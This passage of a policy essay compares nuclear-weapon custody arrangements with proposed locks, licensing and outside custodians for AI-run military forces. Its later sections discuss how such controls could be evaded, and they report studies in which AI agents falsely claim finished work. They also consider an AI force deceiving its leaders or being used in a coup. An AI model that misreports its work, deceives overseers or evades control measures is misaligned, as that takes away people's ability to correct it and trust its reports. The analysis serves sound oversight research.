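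NATO maintains that its arrangements comply fully with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the bombs remain under American custody and control. It describes the arrangements as a sharing of the mission and the political responsibility for it, "not the sharing of nuclear weapons". NATO also points out that the arrangements already existed when negotiations on the treaty began, that the Soviet Union knew about them, and that the two superpowers worded the treaty so that it would not prohibit them.

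Russia nevertheless accuses the United States and its allies of violating both articles. One objection concerns wartime, for which the treaty's text makes no exception. The munitions support squadrons exist partly to hand bombs over to allied air forces, and once a Dutch or German pilot has taken off with an unlocked bomb, it is hard to say that the United States alone controls it. The other objection is that pilots from countries without nuclear weapons train in peacetime to deliver them. On this view, a country that spends decades preparing to receive nuclear weapons is already acting against its promise not to receive them.

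During the treaty negotiations, American officials told their allies that the United States would not transfer weapons or control over them unless a decision was made to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. On this view, a plan to transfer a bomb in wartime would break no present obligation. Alberque, who defends the legality of the arrangement, also describes American custody of the warheads as exclusive in peacetime.

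The negotiating history favours NATO on training, which Russia can hardly claim was a surprise. Diplomats distinguished "hardware" arrangements, which gave allies a share in the weapons themselves, from "software", such as consultation, planning and training. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Soviet Union made clear in 1966 that it was not concerned about software, and the United States promised never to give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The main Soviet demand was that West Germany not gain control of nuclear weapons.

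The wartime argument is weaker, because it depends on an understanding that does not appear in the treaty. Most of the countries that joined had no part in the private talks, and they could reasonably have expected a ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" to apply in wartime, when a transfer would matter most. But the two governments that drafted the articles knew about NATO's plans and went ahead, which is strong evidence that they did not mean to forbid those plans. NATO has a good case that the drafters accepted the arrangement, but a weaker one that the treaty's text plainly permits it.

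Russia undermined its own complaint in March 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He pointed out that the United States had been doing this with its allies for decades, and said Russia would do the same without violating its obligations. He cannot consistently call the arrangement unlawful in Belgium while defending it in Belarus, unless the Russian version involves no wartime transfer.

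### British aircraft and possible new hosts

As recently as 2023, NATO's head of nuclear policy saw no need to change where the bombs were. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy at least 12 nuclear-capable F-35As and join the sharing arrangement. RAF aircraft have not had a nuclear role since 1998. The F-35As will be based at RAF Marham, about 30 kilometres from Lakenheath, where 24 storage vaults from the 1990s remain. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, expect the mission to begin in the early 2030s, although the *Bulletin* estimates put it in the middle of the decade.

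Britain has its own warheads for its submarines, but the F-35As would presumably carry American B61-12s, restoring the division of control the two countries had with Thor. Article II of the treaty would not apply to Britain because it is a nuclear-weapon state. Article I would still forbid an American transfer, so Washington would need the same argument about wartime that it uses for its other allies.

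In 2026 the discussion spread to countries much closer to Russia. The Financial Times reported on 1 June that American officials were discussing whether to deploy nuclear-capable aircraft in more European countries, though one of its sources said no agreement was imminent (Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). Within days, Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were talking to Washington about their nuclear roles. On 17 June the Finnish parliament voted to lift Finland's ban on nuclear weapons.

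The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American bases and forces in Europe, due to end around mid-December. The Nuclear Planning Group met the same day and issued its first public statement on nuclear deterrence since 2007, promising to modernize NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning. At the end of July, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said the alliance was adapting its deterrence, according to n-tv's *Rutte* (2026).

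None of this yet amounts to a new storage site. A country could host nuclear-capable aircraft without the bombs, or certify its own aircraft while the bombs stayed in Germany or Italy. Either arrangement would keep warheads and aircraft further apart than they are at Volkel. Storing bombs in Poland would contradict the NATO-Russia Founding Act of 1997, in which NATO said it had no intention of building nuclear storage sites on the territory of new members. Several analysts, however, have considered that commitment void since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

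If the United States built vaults at bases in Poland or Lithuania, each base would need its own American squadron, nearer to Russian forces than any in the present arrangement. The political risk that worried American officials about Greece and Turkey seems low in these countries. The greater danger would be a fast-moving attack, which would revive the pressure to load the bombs early or send out the codes in advance.

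### French aircraft abroad

France has offered its neighbours a different arrangement. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", which could allow French nuclear strike aircraft to deploy temporarily in other European countries. He also said France would increase its number of warheads. Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain have said they intend to discuss nuclear cooperation with France, and Poland has shown interest. In May Norway said it would join nine other countries in working out how French weapons could contribute to European security.

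France would keep sole control throughout. *Strategic shift* (Forrester, 2026) explains that France has kept its nuclear planning separate from NATO's since the 1960s, even after it rejoined the alliance's command structure in 2009. French crews would fly French aircraft with French weapons, on the French president's orders. A host would lend its airfield and could ask the aircraft to leave, but its own pilots would never stand ready to carry French weapons.

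Hosting nuclear-armed French aircraft would avoid most of the trouble American custodians have had with their hosts. No allied crew would be trained to take the weapon, so the guards would not have to restrain people they worked beside, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transfers would hardly come into question. But the host would gain less influence. A Belgian government can prevent the use of a bomb at Kleine Brogel by grounding its own pilots, whereas a government hosting French aircraft would have to block a runway or close its airspace.

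The French arrangement also has no outside custodian. If a French commander tried to act without authority, the only safeguards would be the French forces' own procedures and locks.

France will need more aircraft if it wants to disperse them. It plans to station two nuclear squadrons at Luxeuil, in eastern France, by 2035, which would double its number of nuclear-capable Rafale fighters. In April 2025 it sent Rafales, including some from a nuclear base, to Sweden for an exercise, but this was before Macron announced the new policy.

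### Russian weapons in Belarus

The Russian arrangement in Belarus looks more like NATO's. Russia has supplied Belarus with Iskander missile launchers that can fire nuclear warheads, and Belarusian Su-25 aircraft are supposed to be able to carry nuclear bombs. Outside analysts believe Russia would keep control of the warheads. The most likely storage site is a depot near Asipovichy, in the centre of the country, where satellite images show several new layers of fencing, a communications antenna and a rail station under construction. Garages for the Iskander launchers are about 10 kilometres to the west, so the warheads and missiles would be kept apart.

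The custodian would be the 12th Main Directorate of the Russian Defence Ministry, which maintains and transports Russia's nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues expect its personnel to staff the site and to have separate living quarters. This might make them less dependent on their host than many American custodians were, although a small foreign force in the middle of the country would still rely heavily on its host.

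It is uncertain whether Russia keeps nuclear warheads in Belarus. Putin said in June 2023 that the first had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said soon afterwards that most of them were there. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that the storage site was only nearing completion. Russia may have used a temporary site, or it may intend to bring the warheads in during a crisis. It has also deployed the Oreshnik, a newer missile that can carry nuclear warheads, to Belarus.

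The speed of the Belarusian training also raises doubts. Crews reportedly began in early April 2023, and by mid-April the Belarusian Defence Ministry had released a video of a pilot explaining his new nuclear role. Certifying NATO crews and aircraft can take months or years. Either Russia sets a much lower standard, or the video was mainly for show.

Lukashenko claims a personal veto over the use of the weapons, which he has also called "our weapons". The veto is plausible in one narrow sense, because he could order Belarusian crews not to fire, just as a NATO host could ground its pilots, but he could not stop Russia from firing its own missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch nuclear weapons independently.

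Much less is known about Russia's arrangement with Belarus than about NATO's. Satellite images show the fences at Asipovichy, but not whether the warheads have coded locks, who keeps the codes, or how many Russians a Belarusian crew would have to get past to reach a weapon.

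## Human-approval rules and authorization locks for military AI

An American nuclear bomb stored in a European vault is unusable until someone sends a code, which the allied pilots who would carry the bomb do not have. Few other weapons have a similar lock. As armed forces give AI systems work that staff officers and weapon crews used to do, governments have mostly responded with rules about which people must approve what. Proposals for physical locks come mainly from people trying to control computer chips.

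### How much AI systems already do

The main American system for AI-assisted targeting is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and helps staff decide what to strike. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the deputy defense secretary made it a program of record in March 2026, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans. Small Wars Journal (2026) repeats a New Yorker account that a user needs four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it.

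NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have shared the work, so each could have taken longer over a decision.

Early in the campaign, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but no longer was by 2016. A Guardian writer named Baker, quoted in Small Wars Journal, blamed the people who had not updated a database and others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

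A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that was true of the strike on the school, someone approved it, but the approval protected nobody because that person relied on the same outdated record as the software. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

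People still do most of the work of operating the weapons. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. According to CSIS, it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit its target, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukrainian software called Delta tracks the drones and combines their video with other intelligence. Automatic target recognition is routine. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

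No country has an AI-run force yet, but the United States is building an organization that could become one. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memorandum of 30 November requires it to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The reported milestones concern a commander, careers in robotics, and powers to buy equipment, but none concerns a separate body that would hold anything the command needs to fight.

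### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. In a semi-autonomous system a person chooses the target, and in an operator-supervised system a person watches and can step in. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse these terms.

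The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requirement is looser than the official's statement to NOTUS implied, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon into a certain area for a certain time, and the weapon may then choose its own targets.

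Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon. More importantly, they approve a type of weapon rather than a particular attack, so the unit that operates it needs no further approval from them once it is in service.

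The directive may have changed since late July 2026, when an update was still pending. President Trump had ordered the update in June, to be finished within 90 days and followed by a review every year. CSIS argues that the new version should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile itself. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Covering mission planning would close a gap, because software that writes the target list can shape an attack even if a person launches every missile.

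The Senate Armed Services Committee went into more detail in its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), each system would need human supervision, a means of stopping it, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Its operational test office would check that the systems worked as expected, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

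By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Even if the Senate's rules become law, a weapon's own operators and commanders will control the means of stopping it. That helps when a machine malfunctions, but not when a commander doesn't intend to stop the weapon.

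Congress has an outside inspector, the Government Accountability Office. In October 2026 the office found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Like Holifield's subcommittee in 1960, it can examine a programme and embarrass the people in charge, but it controls no part of the system that it could withhold.

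### Who decides on nuclear use

American policy on AI and nuclear weapons has been more definite, though some of it has recently lapsed. In the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024, President Biden's administration turned this promise into a prohibition in the framework accompanying his memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that might mention them.

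Congress also put a policy into law in the defence authorization act of December 2024, which states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision sets no penalty for violations and assigns nobody to check compliance. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) would prohibit the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the Senate committee's draft would prohibit its use for any decision to do so.

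The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Under the committee's wording, an AI system could judge that an attack was under way, choose the targets for a response, and give the president one recommended option with a few minutes to consider it. The president would still decide whether to strike back, as the law required.

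The United States and China have twice announced agreement on the subject. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is a written statement, not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a means of verification.

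The understanding of November 2026 is broader and less formal. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in a report with the same title, write that he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Both reports rely on his spoken account. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

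"Involved" could describe a general who approves each strike or a technician who only switches the system on. Under both statements, each country would also supply its own humans. In the Thor squadrons, Britain and the United States each held a key that the other needed. Neither the United States nor China would hold anything that could stop the other's forces.

### American policy on outside off-switches

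NSPM-11 treats an outsider's ability to disable a military AI system as a danger. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also forbids material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

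The military reason for the ban on disabling a system is that a supplier that can switch off a targeting system during a battle has a veto over the battle, and an enemy who breaks into the supplier's computers might gain the same veto. The exact wording of the ban matters for a custodian. The memorandum's ban covers companies and adversaries, and it is unclear whether government approval could create an exception. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the ban as covering every entity, "commercial or otherwise", but only if it acts without prior approval.

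Neither version rules out a lock that the government chooses to install. A separate federal agency could hold the codes, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once held bombs. But the policy makes it very difficult for the company that built an AI system to act as its custodian, and that company is currently the only outside party with the technical means to do so.

CSIS makes a similar argument by comparing military AI with nuclear weapons. It says the government should own the software that directs large numbers of drones, because such a capability "cannot sit inside a private company any more than the nuclear arsenal could". The comparison is fair but incomplete, because government ownership did not settle the custody question for nuclear weapons. The American government owned every bomb in 1947, and officials spent the next twenty years arguing over which part of the government should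 hold them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a government's own leaders could use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power by force has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems replace them, a small group could do it without their consent. The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

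Buying from several suppliers protects against a company that secretly makes its systems loyal to itself, but it would not help if all the systems obeyed the same commander. The limit on how much of the force any one person can command addresses that problem by dividing the force into parts that could oppose each other. A country could also use a different safeguard and give an outsider something that every part needs.

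### Chips that run on a licence

The most developed proposal for an authorization lock is for the specialized chips that train and run large AI models. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists "offline licensing" as one of several ways to enforce limits on chips that the United States sells abroad. In a typical scheme, the licensing office digitally signs messages with a private key, and each chip contains a matching public key that can check signatures but not produce them.

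1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and installs the office's public key.
2. The owner applies for a licence. If the office agrees, it signs a message that contains the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of computing time.
3. The owner loads the message into the chip. The chip checks the signature and rejects a licence that belongs to another chip or that it has already used.
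4. The chip counts its work against the allowance. When the allowance runs out, it stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

The chip can be licensed without an internet connection, because someone can bring the licence in on a disk, so the method could work on a classified military network. In the export proposals, the manufacturer or a government office would issue the licences to restrain a foreign buyer. Restraining a country's own armed forces would take the same hardware but a different licensing office that the forces did not command.

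Parts of a licence-based lock for AI chips are already on the market. Intel has sold server processors in which a purchased licence turns on extra features, and some AI chips can prove their identity and software version to a remote computer. There are published designs for the complete scheme, in which the entire chip stops working without a current licence.

The playbook also suggests checking where chips are by timing their replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to another continent, but not who was using it or whether it had moved across town.

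The main objection to chip licensing is that the owner holds the chip and can attack the licence check with whatever time and equipment he has. If a single piece of firmware checks the licence, he has to defeat only that firmware. One design instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the authorization independently and obstructs an essential operation if the authorization is missing, so an attacker would have to disable all of them without ruining the chip.

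That is a good defense against physical tampering, and it comes closer than the first permissive action links did to Wiesner's fourth objective of making a weapon useless to an organized group that has seized it. But all the blocks would accept licenses signed with the same key, so someone who stole the key or bribed the official in charge of it could license every chip without opening any of them.

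A chip licence also fails differently from a nuclear lock, because the chip keeps working until its licence runs out. Suppose licences last 30 days and a force turns against its government at a random point in the month. It will have an average of 15 days of computing left, and at most 30, which is long enough for a coup. Daily licences would reduce this to a day at most, but an enemy who cut off the licensing office for two days would shut down the whole force. General Lemnitzer raised much the same objection to the first nuclear locks.

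Licensing would also have little effect on weapons already deployed. A drone may run a small model on an ordinary onboard processor, so it would keep flying after the large computers that planned its mission had stopped.

### Dividing the key to a model

A different approach would protect the AI model itself. A trained model consists largely of a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. An organization can encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among several holders, so that none of them can start or copy the model alone.

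A key that needs two holders can be made using a straight line on a graph. The point where the line crosses the vertical axis is the secret key, and each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. One point alone does not reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two points determine the line and therefore reveal the key. A key that needs three holders uses a parabola instead. More people can receive points than have to cooperate.

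The organization would store only the encrypted weights. To load the model on a new set of computers, an operator would submit a request naming the machines and the purpose. Each key holder would check the request and, if satisfied, send their share of the key to a protected processor, which would reconstruct the key and decrypt the weights in its own memory. The operator could then use the model without seeing the key.

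Similar arrangements exist outside the military. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has a master key that lets computers confirm that the records behind those names are genuine. It uses the key at two sites, each with seven volunteers from outside its staff, at least three of whom normally have to attend. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using two-party authorization for access to its model weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte file, which might give guards time to notice.

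The two approvers at a company normally have the same employer, as the two American custodians at a NATO site did. They can stop a thief or a careless colleague, but both would be under pressure if the order came from their employer's leaders. A military version could give one share of the key to the defence ministry, another to a court or a legislature's security office, and a third to the developer, although NSPM-11 would probably rule out any arrangement in which the armed forces needed the developer's share.

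The harder objection is that the holders give their approval only at the start. Once their shares have unlocked a model, it may run for months on thousands of tasks they never considered. They could require new approval every week or for each type of mission, and the protected processor could erase the key when the approval expired. The holders would then have much the same power as a licensing office and face the same tradeoff, since an enemy could exploit short approval periods and a disloyal commander could exploit long ones.

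### Signed orders for individual weapons

The closest equivalent to a permissive action link would be a lock in the weapon's firing circuit. Before a mission, an authorizing office would sign an order naming the weapon, the area and the hours in which it could attack. A small sealed chip, separate from the computer that steers the weapon and picks its targets, would check the signature and close the circuit only within those limits. The AI system could plan the attack and fly the drone to the target, but it could not detonate the warhead without a signed order, which it could not forge.

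Keeping the lock on a separate computer from the AI system matters most. If the AI system also controlled the lock, a fault or an intruder in that system would affect the lock too.

Commanders would object that communications fail. CSIS describes the link between a drone and its operator as the drone's main weakness, and jamming is a large part of why armies want autonomy. A lock that needed a message in mid-flight would bring that weakness back. Loading the signed order before take-off avoids this, but then the office can no longer cancel it. The sealed chip also has to determine its location without relying on the steering computer or on a satellite signal that the enemy may be faking, which makes a boundary on a map harder to enforce than a time limit.

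The number of weapons is a further difficulty. The American nuclear stockpile in Europe peaked in the thousands, whereas Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. An office that examined each drone as carefully as a nuclear release would stop the war effort, while signing orders in batches of ten thousand would mean trusting whoever compiled the batch. Such locks seem more practical for weapons that a force has in small numbers and that could do the most damage, such as long-range missiles, or for the depots where it stores the explosive charges for its drones.

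## How an outside custodian would work with an AI-run force

Long-range missiles are probably the easiest weapons for an outside custodian to hold back from an AI-run force. A force has fairly few of them, and each needs small parts that a person can remove and carry away. The custodian would be a human unit that the force did not pay, promote or command, unlike the military officers who kept bombs for the Atomic Energy Commission. It would take release orders from civilian leaders.

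Unauthorized use could begin in several ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberattack as ways to take over an automated military. Cyberattack would be particularly attractive to an enemy because it could give him control of the weapons and deny them to their owner. An AI system might also attack without anyone plotting it, because of a fault or because it followed its instructions in a way nobody had intended. The custodian would not need to know which of these had happened, since a missile without its arming part would fail in every case.

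*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes between what an AI system can technically reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a system might have access to a social media site and read posts there but lack permission to publish any. Possessing a weapon differs from having authority to use it in much the same way. But a permission is often just a software setting that whoever took over the force's computers might be able to change, while removing a part takes away the access itself.

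### The four forms of separation

NATO's custodians withheld a capsule or an arming plug from the slower weapons, and this method would carry over best. The AI systems could maintain the missiles, move the launchers and rehearse every step except the last, while the missing parts stayed in a safe that no computer could open. To get them, the force would have to send people or robots to break into a guarded building, which would be as conspicuous as the "act of force" in NATO's definition of custody.

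Joint launch control, as with Thor, would put a person with a key into the launch sequence. The key would have to physically break the firing circuit, because if it only sent a message to the computer running the countdown, that computer could go ahead without it. The key holder would also know little beyond what the force's screens displayed, and two people looking at the same false display will probably agree with each other. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, doubts that the traditional two-man rule is still an adequate safeguard in an era of information warfare.

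Posting a sentry to guard a complete weapon was the weakest custody arrangement in 1960, and it would be weaker still if the weapon were on an automated launcher. The American sentry could at least see allied pilots running towards their aircraft. A sentry at an automated launcher would have no such warning, and he could do little to stop a launch unless he had a switch that cut the launcher's power.

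A coded lock is the fastest of the four to undo, but a code that reached one of the force's computers could reach all of them within seconds. Each missile would therefore need its own code. The custodian would have to enter it through separate equipment wired directly to the lock, so the force's computers never handled it. The lock should also close again after a set time, because nobody can take back a code from a machine that may have copied it.

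### An illustration with 40 launchers

Suppose an AI-run force has 40 launchers, ten in each of four areas, with one missile per launcher. Each missile is missing a part needed to arm it, and a human custodial unit keeps the 40 parts in a guarded depot. When civilian leaders order a release, the unit's teams authenticate the order, drive to the launchers and fit the parts. The response time is the time between the unit receiving the order and the deadline for the missiles to be ready.

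The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) quotes former Minuteman launch officer Bruce Blair's estimates of the times for a similar job. In his scenario, crews go from silo to silo to reset a safety switch that has isolated the missiles from launch signals. He allowed two teams for every ten missiles, one hour for preparation and the first drive, 1.5 hours at each silo and 0.15 hours between silos. A team would therefore finish its *n*th missile after 1 + 1.5*n* + 0.15(*n* − 1) hours.

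That gives 2.5 hours for the first missile, 4.15 hours for the second and 9.1 hours for the fifth. With eight teams for its 40 launchers, the custodial unit would have eight missiles ready within four hours. The next eight would be ready nine minutes after the four-hour mark. To have all 40 ready in four hours, the unit would need a team for each launcher.

The table compares these two arrangements with two faster ones. The ten minutes for a custodian at the launcher and the thirty seconds for a code are assumptions.

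| Arrangement | Time until ready | Ready in 4 hours | Ready in 15 minutes | Ready in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in a depot, 8 teams | 2.5 hours for the first 8, 9.1 hours for all 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts in a depot, 40 teams | 2.5 hours | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts in a safe at each launcher, with custodians living there | 10 minutes | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Parts already fitted, code sent from outside | 30 seconds | 40 | 40 | 40 |

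On these figures, the parts can stay in the depot if leaders can wait at least two and a half hours. If leaders can wait between ten minutes and two and a half hours, the custodians have to live beside the launchers, as they did with the Nike Hercules. If leaders can wait less than ten minutes, there is no time to install the parts, and the custodians have to rely on the lock alone.

Blair's figures are for turning a switch, so they are only a proxy for the time needed to fit an arming part. His 1.5 hours at each silo also includes an hour of waiting for a security plug in the entry hatch to open. A launcher without such a hatch might take half an hour, but the parts would still have to come from a depot, so a fifteen-minute response would be impossible.

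The fifteen-minute case looks much worse if the time is counted from the first warning of an attack. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) describes Russian procedures that had to fit into less than fifteen minutes, with a few minutes each for detecting the attack, deciding what to do and sending out the order. If those steps took three minutes each, six minutes would remain, and a custodian who needed ten would be too late even with the safe beside him.

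A one-minute response time leaves no room for a human decision. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* puts the American launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, even without an outside custodian to wait for. Leaders who wanted their missiles to respond in one minute would have to send the codes before knowing whether they were needed. The missiles would then already be unlocked, so the custodian could not stop a launch by withholding the codes.

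Longer response times also reduce the number of staff needed. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes teams of two maintenance workers and two guards. Forty such teams would put 160 people on duty at a time. Covering every hour of the week takes about four crews, so the unit would need about 640 people. If longer response times allowed it to use eight teams, it would need about 128. With 640 people, a government could instead keep four custodians at every launcher around the clock, but they would be split into forty small groups, each keeping a part close to the machine it would arm.

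The government could keep eight missiles fitted and locked for a quick response, and store the parts for the other 32 in the depot. Someone who stole the codes could then fire at most eight missiles. NATO did something similar when it armed two aircraft per squadron and left the other bombs in storage.

A single depot would be a tempting target because one strike on it could make all 40 missiles useless. Blair warns of the same danger for nuclear warheads in central storage. One of his proposals would put the warheads for 225 Minuteman missiles in 225 neighboring silos that are otherwise empty. He estimates that reuniting the American force's warheads and missiles would take days to weeks. The custodians in the example could also divide the parts among several stores, though each store would need its own guards and communications.

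If the launchers were exposed to attack, the outside custodian would face the same pressure as NATO's custodians to have parts fitted in advance and codes released early. Sheltering or hiding the launchers might therefore do more for custody than a better lock.

### What the custodian can count

The custodians could count their numbered parts every morning. If all 40 were in their sealed containers, none was in a missile, whatever the force's computers reported. The custodians would also know if a part was missing, without asking anyone in the force.

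AI systems often misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even so, the models missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

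Multiplying the two figures shows that about 55 percent of all the reports were misleading about how much work the agent had done. Nobody had told the agents to lie, and the files were short enough for each model to take in at once. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the custodian's situation. When the agent lost a tool it needed and the unfinished step was assigned to another system, false reports that the step was complete rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Fitting the arming part would be such a step in an AI-run force, which would have to wait for the custodians to do it. A force that behaved like these agents might tell its leaders that missiles were armed when the parts were still in the depot, or that the parts were back in storage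 after an exercise when some were still in the missiles.

Many false reports are accurate in nearly every detail. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and announced that it was done. A similar military report could describe the maintenance of 40 missiles and be wrong about only one of them.

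These experiments involved office and programming work and do not show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. A military would also test its systems more thoroughly before relying on them. But a report could be false because of carelessness or because somebody has taken over the force, and a custodian needs an independent count in either case.

The count has limits because it covers the parts, not the missiles. It would not reveal an undeclared forty-first missile, a copied part, or a launcher rewired to work without the part. Nor would it show where the missiles were aimed. Blair thinks countries would need to account for every weapon before putting all their warheads in depots, because even a few hidden ones could threaten the rest.

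Custodians could look for tampering by opening missiles at random. If the force had rewired four of the 40, inspecting five would give the custodians about a 43 percent chance of finding at least one. If they drew a new random five each week and the tampering stayed in place, the chance would reach about 89 percent after four weeks. This only works if the custodians choose the missiles themselves and give no notice, since the force could otherwise undo the tampering before they arrived.

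Sandia's *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* explains that monitoring that reveals a mobile launcher's location may make the launcher more vulnerable to attack. Counting the parts in the depot does not reveal where the launchers are, so the custodians could share the count with the legislature, or even with a foreign government, at much less risk.

### A genuine order based on false information

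The custodian's parts and codes protect against an attack that leaders have not ordered. But if the force convinces the leaders that an enemy is attacking, they may give a valid order, and the custodian will then fit the parts.

Leaders have had to deal with false warnings even when nobody was trying to fool them. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway, and its separating stages looked like several missiles. The case President Boris Yeltsin would use to order a nuclear response was opened for emergency use for the first time. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for responding, officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea. According to Blair and colleagues, it was a scientific probe that Norway had told Russia about weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. The Union of Concerned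 Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* describes false alarms in American systems too, including one caused by a training tape and one by a faulty computer chip.

In the example, the depot would have protected against the Norwegian rocket false alarm. If a Russian president had ordered an attack in the sixth minute, the custodians would still have been getting ready to leave when the radar crews corrected their mistake. With a coded lock, the missiles could already have been in the air. This delay is a good reason to prefer a withheld part wherever the response time allows it, even if the lock is just as hard to break.

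Delay helps much less against a deception that lasts for months. An AI-run force would collect much of the intelligence, summarize it and propose the responses. Its leaders might read a long series of reports about a neighbour preparing for war, all consistent because the same systems wrote them. Four more hours with those reports would not change the leaders' minds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that as AI systems take over military control, operations become so opaque and complex that meaningful human oversight is impractical.

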